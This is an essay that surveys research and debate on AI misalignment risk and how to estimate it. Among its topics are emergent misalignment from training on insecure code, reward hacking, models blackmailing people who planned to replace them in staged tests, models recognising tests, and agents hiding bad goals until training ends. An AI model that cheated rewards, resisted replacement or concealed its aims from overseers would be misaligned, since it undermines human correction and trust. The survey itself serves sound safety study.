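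He compares such a machine to image-recognition software, which does not see as people do and can be fooled by carefully designed patterns that would not fool any person. The software still labels pictures of cats well enough for everyday use, including pictures unlike those in its training. A machine's reasons for refusing to seize power could be just as odd, as long as it refuses whenever it has the chance to seize it.

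The refusals he has in mind apply to actions, not outcomes. Someone with a strict rule against lying will not tell a lie today, even to avoid telling five tomorrow. An AI could follow instructions in the same way, shutting down when told to even though it would never follow another instruction. An AI that tried to maximize the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime would have the same reason as the coffee robot to keep itself running.

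Yudkowsky and Soares expect ambition to creep in anyway. An AI with a large, messy collection of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so a little more matter and energy will always help. Carlsmith answers that this gives the machine *some* reason to take over, and that other reasons may outweigh it. With invented numbers, suppose that taking over is worth 10 to a machine, that a failed attempt costs it 30, and that its aversion to trying costs it 4 whatever happens. If the chance of success is s, the machine will try only when

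10s − 30(1 − s) − 4 > 0

which requires s to be above 85 percent. A machine of middling ability will leave the idea alone. A machine that is certain to succeed has no failure to fear, and an aversion of 4 will not hold back a gain of 10. Carlsmith's case is accordingly best for AIs of intermediate ability, and those are the ones he most wants people to use, for research on how to make later AIs safe.

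He has several worries about his own proposal. A machine pursuing a goal hard may find a route that its refusals don't cover, as the coffee robot did with the kitchen door. It may only pretend to have the refusals. They also have to hold the first time it matters, in situations nobody could test, and strange motives make it harder to predict whether they will. He calls relying on such refusals in machines smarter than people "extremely dangerous" and hopes nobody would have to do it for long.

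### From bad code to bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training could broadly undermine a model's refusals. They further trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment.

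They also ran a control in which users asked for insecure code, saying they needed it for educational purposes. A model trained on this version passed the same tests. The harm seemed to come from what the code implied about its writer, as the persona account predicts. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, but giving a teacher flawed code on request is helpful.

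In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. For each subject, they wrote 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Training on either kind of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, slightly more with the subtly wrong answers, while training on correct answers produced none. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

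The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for answering badly instead of giving it written answers to learn from. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a page of bad advice. They took the result as a sign that the bad character was already in the model and easy to bring out.

They then looked for it, using a tool that separates a network's activity into many distinct patterns, called features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", controlled the effect more than any other. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave well. In ordinary text, the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models whose weights are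 public. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. A search of a million web pages for text that activated the features repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues reported that training on 200 harmless examples removed the damage completely, but Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that such repairs can hide the problem. They trained models on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked them the usual test questions twice, the second time with an instruction to write each answer as Python code.

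| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, answers written as Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the ordinary test would have passed all of these models. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations had the same hidden fault. In another version, 20 percent of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

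The original control was also weaker than it seemed. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code requested for educational use, misbehaved when the test questions contained phrases from its training data.

These experiments partly support separability, because GPT-4o could be decent or vicious with nearly the same knowledge, and the model that learned the fish recipes did as well as the original on a test of truthful answers. But when researchers changed one of a model's habits, its whole character changed too, which separability neither predicts nor rules out. This can also help developers, as when Tice and colleagues' models behaved better in situations that the added documents never mentioned.

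### When cheating earns the reward

Betley's team chose bad examples on purpose. A model can also learn bad behaviour without such examples through reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes, and training that rewards passing tests would reward this too.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid published a study of this using the company's production environments, the tasks on which it trains its commercial models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that when the models learned to hack their rewards, they became egregiously misaligned in general, although nobody had tried to make them so.

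The misalignment probably came from the cheating, not from long training with rewards in general. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a later experiment in which misalignment rose at about the time that models learned to cheat, and did not rise in training runs where they never learned to.

Anthropic's remedy follows from the example of the school play. Its researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, a method they call inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but the cheating no longer suggested that they had a bad character. In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment, models trained this way scored about as well as those that had never cheated.

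Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation leaves some hidden misalignment too. The inoculating sentence can trigger it, and so can harmless sentences of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. Models showed less of it when they learned from their own answers or from written-out reasoning. Anthropic's real training probably includes both, so inoculation may work better there than in most of these tests.

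Models that learn to cheat in training do not always become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment in models that had learned to hack rewards on real coding tasks, though these models deceived people more and were more inclined to sabotage oversight. Nobody can yet predict which result a given course of training will produce.

LeCun and Zador said that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. Here, engineers rewarded models for passing tests, and the models passed them but also developed a character that nobody had intended. People who share LeCun and Zador's confidence can point out that the engineers noticed the problem and prevented most of the harm by adding a sentence or two of instructions.

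### Whether models have preferences of their own

A bad character is not quite the same as a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for something more like goals by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

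They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which measures how much that value fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap between the values into a probability using the normal distribution. If the gap is 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. A model whose answers were haphazard would not fit any set of values well. Larger models fitted better than small ones. They also contradicted themselves less: among the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a circle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

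Some of the values were ugly. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. The ten-to-one ratio looks more precise than it is, because Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of saving N lives grows with the logarithm of N. Under that assumption, doubling the gap in value turns a ratio of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1, so fairly modest preferences can produce startling ratios.

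Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values. Preserving its current values is one of the aims that Bostrom expected almost any agent to have. But the larger models were also more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion.

Larger models also had more similar values. This counts against the statistical reading of separability, on which intelligence and values are unrelated in the machines that people build, but not against Bostrom's claim about possible machines. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the values converge because the models learn from much the same text. Developers could use different text or retrain the model. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including on questions outside the training.

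Two studies from June 2026 cast doubt on how meaningful these preferences are. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from weakest to strongest. If a model would rather protect a forest than build a library, it should still choose the forest when the forest is twice as big. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often a model's likelihood of choosing an outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

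| Model | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a drop from 50 to 48 percent anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model was less consistent than the middle one, and time to reason improved consistency more than size did.

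Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for what they said they preferred. They first repeated Mazeika's procedure on seven models, and the fitted values correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they had the models write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which ranked either high or low among that model's own preferences. Other language models judged pairs of entries without being shown what the sponsor had promised.

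Entries written for a favourite outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written when the prompt urged them to try hard won 76.8 percent of the time against entries written without the urging. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries written for no cause.

Preferences that predict nearly every answer on a questionnaire but don't affect the work are very different from the paperclip maker's goal. They fit Belrose and Pope's suspicion that a trained network is a collection of habits suited to different situations. The models did produce weaker entries for harmful causes, which Zhou and Ackerman had picked because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them. Behaviour was therefore affected by an aversion to a certain kind of action, which is what Carlsmith hopes to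 rely on. Neither study covers models that have had long training in pursuing goals over days or weeks.

### How recent models behave

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was nervous in early 2025. Models trained heavily with rewards were lying, cheating on coding tests and, in staged scenarios, blackmailing people who planned to replace them. By January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, he was more optimistic than ever.

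His main evidence is automated auditing. One language model tries to draw the tested model into misbehaving by making up a situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model could prevent by letting people come to harm. Another model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

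Leike was struck by how little it took to deal with blackmail and similar behaviour. A colleague put together some example answers, training scenarios and synthetic data for the reward model. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

The measure has obvious weaknesses, and Leike calls it very imperfect. The company that makes the model also runs the audit, and another language model grades it. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a test can miss a lot when its questions don't resemble the training data. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Leike's team checked for this in Opus 4.5 by examining its internal activity. They found and removed a set of training data that was making the model more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness explains only a small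 part of the improvement, at least for Anthropic's models.

Later models have still misbehaved outside staged scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the break-ins during its misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The company judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems around them were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, through 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, and that a wider search through 481 million found no others. Four is a small number, but Leike's measure also depends on automated searches like the one that missed a real break-in.

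In all four incidents, the models appear to have been trying too hard to finish a task somebody had given them, not carrying out a secret plan of their own.

### Leike and Hubinger on the hard part

Hubinger was as positive as Leike about the models of late 2025. He thought most of them were fairly well aligned, and said he would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's considered values over a typical person's, but he worried about later models. In early 2024 he had described three ways training could produce a dangerous model and given a probability that each would be catastrophic. He revisited them in November 2025.

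| Route to a dangerous model | Hubinger's estimate in 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces an agent with bad goals | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, because much larger predictors have remained predictors |
| Training with rewards selects a bad character | 10–15% | This has happened, but only with characters that were easy to catch |
| Long projects in the real world turn the model into an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Still the greatest concern, and hardly tested |

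The bad characters were easy to catch because they wrote their plans in their reasoning and behaved like film villains. Hubinger doesn't expect this to last. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training with rewards favours imitating the familiar AI of fiction instead. A more capable model may earn more reward by acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would. If that character is misaligned, it could be much better at hiding its misalignment.

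He is most concerned about training models on long jobs, such as running a company for years. Gaining money, influence and security helps with almost any such job, so training would directly reward seeking power. Enough of this training might replace the borrowed characters with a single agent that plans for the long term. If its goals were wrong, it would have a reason to behave well until training was over, so training could not correct them. Companies have an obvious commercial motive to train models for this work.

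Leike and Hubinger agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both think the progress on existing models is real, and that it came because people can still read what a model does, recognize bad behaviour and train it away. Both expect this to stop working once models do things people can't follow, and neither claims to know what to do then. Leike calls overseeing such models the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. The two men's views are not independent, since they work for the same company and Hubinger thanks Leike for comments on his essay.

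They differ over how much of the hard problem people have to solve themselves. Leike argues, in effect, that people can delegate it. They need only build an AI that is as good at safety research as they are and trustworthy enough to do it, and that AI can work out how to align a superintelligence. People could check its work because safety research is their own field. Leike says Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code.

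Hubinger thinks this is a very good plan, but not one to depend on. The AI doing the research has to be aligned too, and that might require solving some of the problems it was supposed to solve. The work may also take longer than a race between companies allows. A reader of Leike's essay argued that human scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, in small judgements throughout their work.

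Leike adds in a footnote that while Claude is easy to improve, it would also be "pretty easy" to make an evil version that is just as smart and just as capable of acting on its own.

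## From a possible safe design to a probability of catastrophe

If an evil version of Claude would be easy to make, knowing how to make a good one is not enough. A safe design protects people only if all of the following are true:

1. Such a design exists.
2. It still works in systems more capable than people.
3. Every developer able to cause a catastrophe uses it.

The probability of all three is their product, provided that each figure assumes the earlier conditions hold. Here are invented figures for two people:

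| | It exists | It works | Everyone uses it | It protects people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Cautious | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.105 |

The cautious person thinks a safe design probably exists, but gives it about a 10 percent chance of protecting anyone. Proof that it existed would raise that chance to 15 percent, while a guarantee that every developer would use it would raise the chance to 35 percent. Someone with these beliefs should therefore worry more about adoption than about finding a design.

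Multiplying separate estimates of the three factors gives the wrong answer if the factors are correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that AI safety is an easy problem, in which case each factor is 0.9, and that otherwise each is 0.1. Each factor averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, about 36.5 percent, because the factors are either all high or all low.

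A connection between whether a design works and whether everyone uses it can also lower the chance of both happening. A strict design that leaves an AI little freedom might have a 90 percent chance of working but only a 10 percent chance of being used by everyone, while for a looser design these chances might be 10 percent and 90 percent. If researchers are equally likely to find either design, each factor averages 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. But each design has only a 9 percent chance of both working and being used by everyone.

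The cautious person's remaining 89.5 percent is not the probability of catastrophe either, because other safeguards might still work. Ordinary training might produce decent AI, monitors might catch a bad one, or governments might halt development in time. So

probability of catastrophe = (1 − probability that the design protects people) × probability that everything else fails

If the other safeguards fail 20 percent of the time, the cautious person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is about 18 percent and the confident person's is 0.6 percent. If they fail 5 percent of the time, the cautious person's estimate drops to 4.5 percent. But the other safeguards may not be independent of the design, because a race that led companies to skip a safe design could also lead them to skip monitoring.

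### Who would leave out the brakes

LeCun's comparison with building cars without brakes works well for faults that show up quickly and hurt the customer. But a hidden fault in an AI's goals might not show up for years, and most victims of a catastrophe would be people who never chose to use that AI.

It also becomes harder to get every developer to use the safe design as more of them become able to cause a catastrophe. If there are ten such developers, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of using it, the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it is about 90 percent. A law requiring all ten to use the design would make their ten choices much closer to a single decision, so people who expect such a law can reasonably be more confident that all ten will use it.

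Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that incentives favour safety. If economic pressure determines which AIs companies build, he expects it to push strongly against any that want to destroy humanity. This is convincing for desires that customers or regulators can detect. It offers little protection against the model Hubinger worries about, which behaves well until its training is over, because customers and regulators can't act against a fault they can't see.

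A safe design may also cost more or do less. Bengio told Wiblin that the leading AI companies are so focused on staying competitive that they attend only to small changes to their current methods. Trying Scientist AI, his predictor without goals, would take staff and new code as well as money. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to the project would fall behind its main competitor if the project failed. A company already losing might find the bet more attractive, but Wiblin wasn't sure which company that would be.

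Some readers of the interview doubted that Scientist AI could compete even if a company built it. One thought an army that asks its AI where to aim would be at a disadvantage against an army that gives its AI the gun, and that a business that asks an AI for advice would be at a similar disadvantage against one staffed entirely by AI. Bengio wants to turn his predictor into an agent partly for this reason, but the reader couldn't see how a system trained only to predict would match one trained by acting.

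Another reader thought the risk of catastrophe from misalignment would be under 1.5 percent if people used a trustworthy, slightly superhuman Scientist AI and held back more dangerous approaches. Someone replied that the estimate was low mostly because it assumed the dangerous approaches would be held back. The estimate also assumes that the design exists and works, so it can't be evidence that any of these conditions will be met.

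Even a competitive design could come too late. LawZero has raised about $35 million, but a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. LawZero's first products are due only in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right about the timing, a design ready in 2028 won't help unless somebody slows the rest of the field first.

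### What a six-week delay buys

People inside the companies recognize the problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh's newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). This is encouraging, although a company gives up very little by agreeing that everyone should slow down.

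In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that AI risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he thinks the right choices can make it "very small". He relies on what he calls a Race to the Top to spread those choices. For example, when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

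This could plausibly spread practices that burden a company little compared with losing a good researcher, but it is less likely to spread a design that would make the company lose its lead. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead the race on safety, and that this encourages others to join both races.

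Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right by that standard, since six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

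The delay seems to give everyone else much less extra time than its full length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only 2 to 3 days later, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic put off one training run but did not stop its research.

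Amodei's other proposal, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, would do more. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Even the longer delay is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

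Lifland doesn't think two years would be enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough figures to explain why a worried company might keep building superintelligence. Suppose the company thinks a good outcome is 80 percent likely if it gets there first, but only 60 percent likely if a competitor does. If it stops and a competitor carries on, the risk of a bad outcome doubles from 20 to 40 percent. Continuing makes sense on these figures, but each company can believe that it is the careful one, so they may all continue even if they would all prefer that everyone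 stop. The same reasoning can justify leaving out a safe design that would slow a company down.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) estimates the total risk by considering four ways humanity might escape it. Scientists might never be able to build extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If people do build it, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would lead it to do so. Humanity perishes only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failing. Each figure below is the chance that one way works, assuming that those above it have failed.

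| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science gets stuck | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity bans it | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| AI has acceptable goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| People catch bad AI | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of the chance that each route fails differ by a factor of only nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least about 5 percent. To get the risk down to 5 percent, someone who gives an 80 percent chance that science gets stuck or humanity bans powerful AI must still be 75 percent sure that at least one of the other two routes would work if neither happened.

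Svarc's reply focuses on the AI's goals. He argues that countries have goals that conflict with those of many people, and that this alone is no reason to expect a powerful country to destroy humanity. An AI might want some power but also want to avoid violence or defer to people. Cappelen and colleagues accept that conflict need not end in destruction, but point out that countries deter one another, which requires roughly comparable strength. They also say they wanted only to show that nobody should be as sure as the strong optimist that alignment will succeed, not to prove that it would fail. For that purpose, Svarc's examples aren't a complete answer.

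The moderate optimist's 50 percent figures might mean that each route really tends to work half the time, or they might just mean "no idea". Suppose all four routes have the same chance of failing, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The average risk of catastrophe is then 20 percent, not 6.25 percent, because in the worlds where one route is likely to fail, the others are too. A common cause makes catastrophe more likely here because every route has to fail, whereas it made safety more likely in the three-factor calculation because everything had to go right. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, likewise argues that someone with no idea about the routes should reach a higher figure than simple multiplication gives, because of how the routes are related.

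The routes can also interfere with each other. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is one of the more likely causes of a ban. Better oversight would prevent some accidents, so it might remove a reason to ban more dangerous AI later.

The list may also be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that good AIs might restrain bad ones without humans having to detect them, which is close to what Dalrymple now hopes for. Every route to survival that the list omits makes its estimate of the risk too high. Dung therefore treats this estimate as an upper bound. He treats an estimate built from the steps of one disaster as a lower bound, because it omits other disasters. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much.

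### How a blogger reached 2.6 percent

A philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. An alignment researcher reproduces the calculation in a reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Risk still remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
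| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss makes people shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The critic's main objection is that the estimate commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes an event seem improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and answered that each of his figures already assumes the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe have failed. The critic doubts that he adjusted them enough. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably a hard problem, so better methods are also less likely to work. If the last three chances of avoiding catastrophe were 40, 30 and 10 percent instead of 70, 60 and 20, the probability of catastrophe would be about 10 percent, even if his views on ordinary training stayed the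 same.

The critic also shows how the fallacy can produce too much pessimism. Someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence each year, for a hundred years, ends up with a 63 percent chance of doom. This is a problem for Cappelen and colleagues, who argue that small risks build up over the few thousand years their estimate covers. The yearly risk might fall almost to zero once people or trustworthy AIs had the technology under control. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI will keep getting more powerful and that each advance may bring a new danger, but nobody has data showing which view is right.

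The critic also discusses how people use a low estimate. The 2.6 percent figure assumes a good chance that people will shut AI down after a near miss, and it would be 6.5 percent without that assumption. If a government took 2.6 percent as a reason not to prepare for a shutdown, it would make the estimate wrong.

### Why published estimates are hard to compare

Other people give a single figure based on their overall judgement. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collects several. In January 2026, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent if countries had the political will to coordinate and invested heavily in safety.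 Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade.

| Who | Estimate | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Extinction or loss of control through misalignment, at any time | People may ban AI or shut it down |
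| Cappelen and colleagues | At least about 5% | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of human autonomy over a few thousand years | All the main ways to survive are on their list |
| Dalrymple | 5–8% | Human extinction caused by AI | No further progress on alignment |
| Greenblatt | 7% | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | A serious international effort |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | Human extinction within a decade | Not specified |
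| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not specified |

Dalrymple's estimate assumes that alignment research makes no further progress, while Greenblatt's assumes that people try hard to reduce the risk, so the two agree less than they seem to. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, so his estimate would be higher if they were careless. Amodei's 25 percent chance of disaster is also consistent with his claim that the right choices would make the risk very small, since he may doubt that people will make them.

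Hubinger judged current models low-risk when he gave his estimate, and his concern is about later ones. Good behaviour from today's models is therefore consistent with his estimate, though it should lower the estimate somewhat.

### How sure is sure enough

In the 2019 Facebook debate, Bengio suggested that one side might be satisfied with 99.9 percent confidence in safety while the other would not. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to build it.

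A simple calculation shows how. Suppose the benefit of going ahead is B, the loss from a catastrophe is L, and the probability of catastrophe is p. Ignoring the benefit that a catastrophe would also destroy, going ahead is worthwhile if B is greater than pL, that is, if

p < B/L

Someone who considers a catastrophe 100 times as bad as the benefits are good will accept a risk of up to 1 percent, so 99.9 percent confidence is enough. If they consider it 10,000 times as bad, they will accept only 0.01 percent, and the remaining 0.1 percent risk is ten times too high. A 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. But delay could also lead to deaths if AI would have cured diseases sooner, and Amodei gives this a lot of weight.

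The same disagreement underlies arguments about the burden of proof. Sceptics often ask the cautious side to show exactly how AI would destroy humanity, then point out how speculative the answer is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list ways humanity could survive partly so that sceptics have to explain how it will. Where the burden falls doesn't change the probability of catastrophe, only what people do while the evidence is inconclusive. It is reasonable to put more of the burden on whoever proposes the irreversible action.

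The precautionary principle is hard to apply when the danger comes from many small steps. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that each new AI system may add very little risk and bring large benefits, so a cautious regulator who judges one system at a time will approve them all. If each of 100 systems carried an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5 percent. A regulator who considered all 100 together might refuse them. Vredenburgh finds no rule in the principle for choosing between judging systems one at a time and judging them together.

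People's estimates of the risk are a poor guide to what they think should happen. Bentham's Bulldog calls even a 2.6 percent risk, his own estimate, insane and wants the world to do far more about it. Bengio told Wiblin that a 1 percent chance of something going terribly wrong is unacceptable to him. Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but according to Transformer, he also thinks companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Amodei's estimate is about ten times that of Bentham's Bulldog, but he continues to build frontier AI because he thinks less careful people would build it otherwise.

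Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei's 14-day wait is like slowing down to 85 when the driver ought to stop. The comparison shows how little the wait achieves, but it leaves out other AI developers, who are the focus of Amodei's argument against stopping. Häggström's advice is much harder to follow if any of them could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

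## What evidence would settle the dispute

Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory behind Yudkowsky and Soares's warning should make testable predictions about today's AI, though they don't expect the pair to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory about deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent machines. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would make them behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that their theory had always allowed for both.

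Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly, and many different goals could produce the same manner. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody suspects such a plan without specific evidence. The comparison is persuasive in large part because people have long experience of coworkers, who almost never poison anyone, and nobody has similar experience of machines that could defeat humanity.

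In a line-by-line reply to the essay, S.K. points out that no known model could take over the world or even survive without people. A model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now, so both sides should expect it to behave well. On this view, only the behavior of a system that could take over would settle the dispute.

This explains why a model that judges its own strength well holds back. A model with the same ambition but worse judgement would act too early and fail, and somebody would probably notice. The cautious view therefore predicts some clumsy attempts by systems of middling ability before any system succeeds.

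Under probability theory, if seeing an event would raise someone's estimate that a theory is true, then looking for it and not finding it must lower that estimate, at least a little. Yudkowsky and Soares count Claude's blackmail as support for their theory, so they must count each model that passes the same test as evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues count years of mostly good behaviour in their favour, so they must count bad behaviour against their view, even when it looks human and developers can correct it.

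S.K. offers GPT-4o as a counterexample to the claim that models misbehave only in human ways. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. But neither side said beforehand what would count as an alien drive, so it is hard to tell now whether the prediction was right.

### What would change a confident mind

The confident side should also say what would prove it wrong. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safe the way cars and planes did, with people testing successive versions in the world and correcting them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, and that those ideas must work the first time once it is able to.

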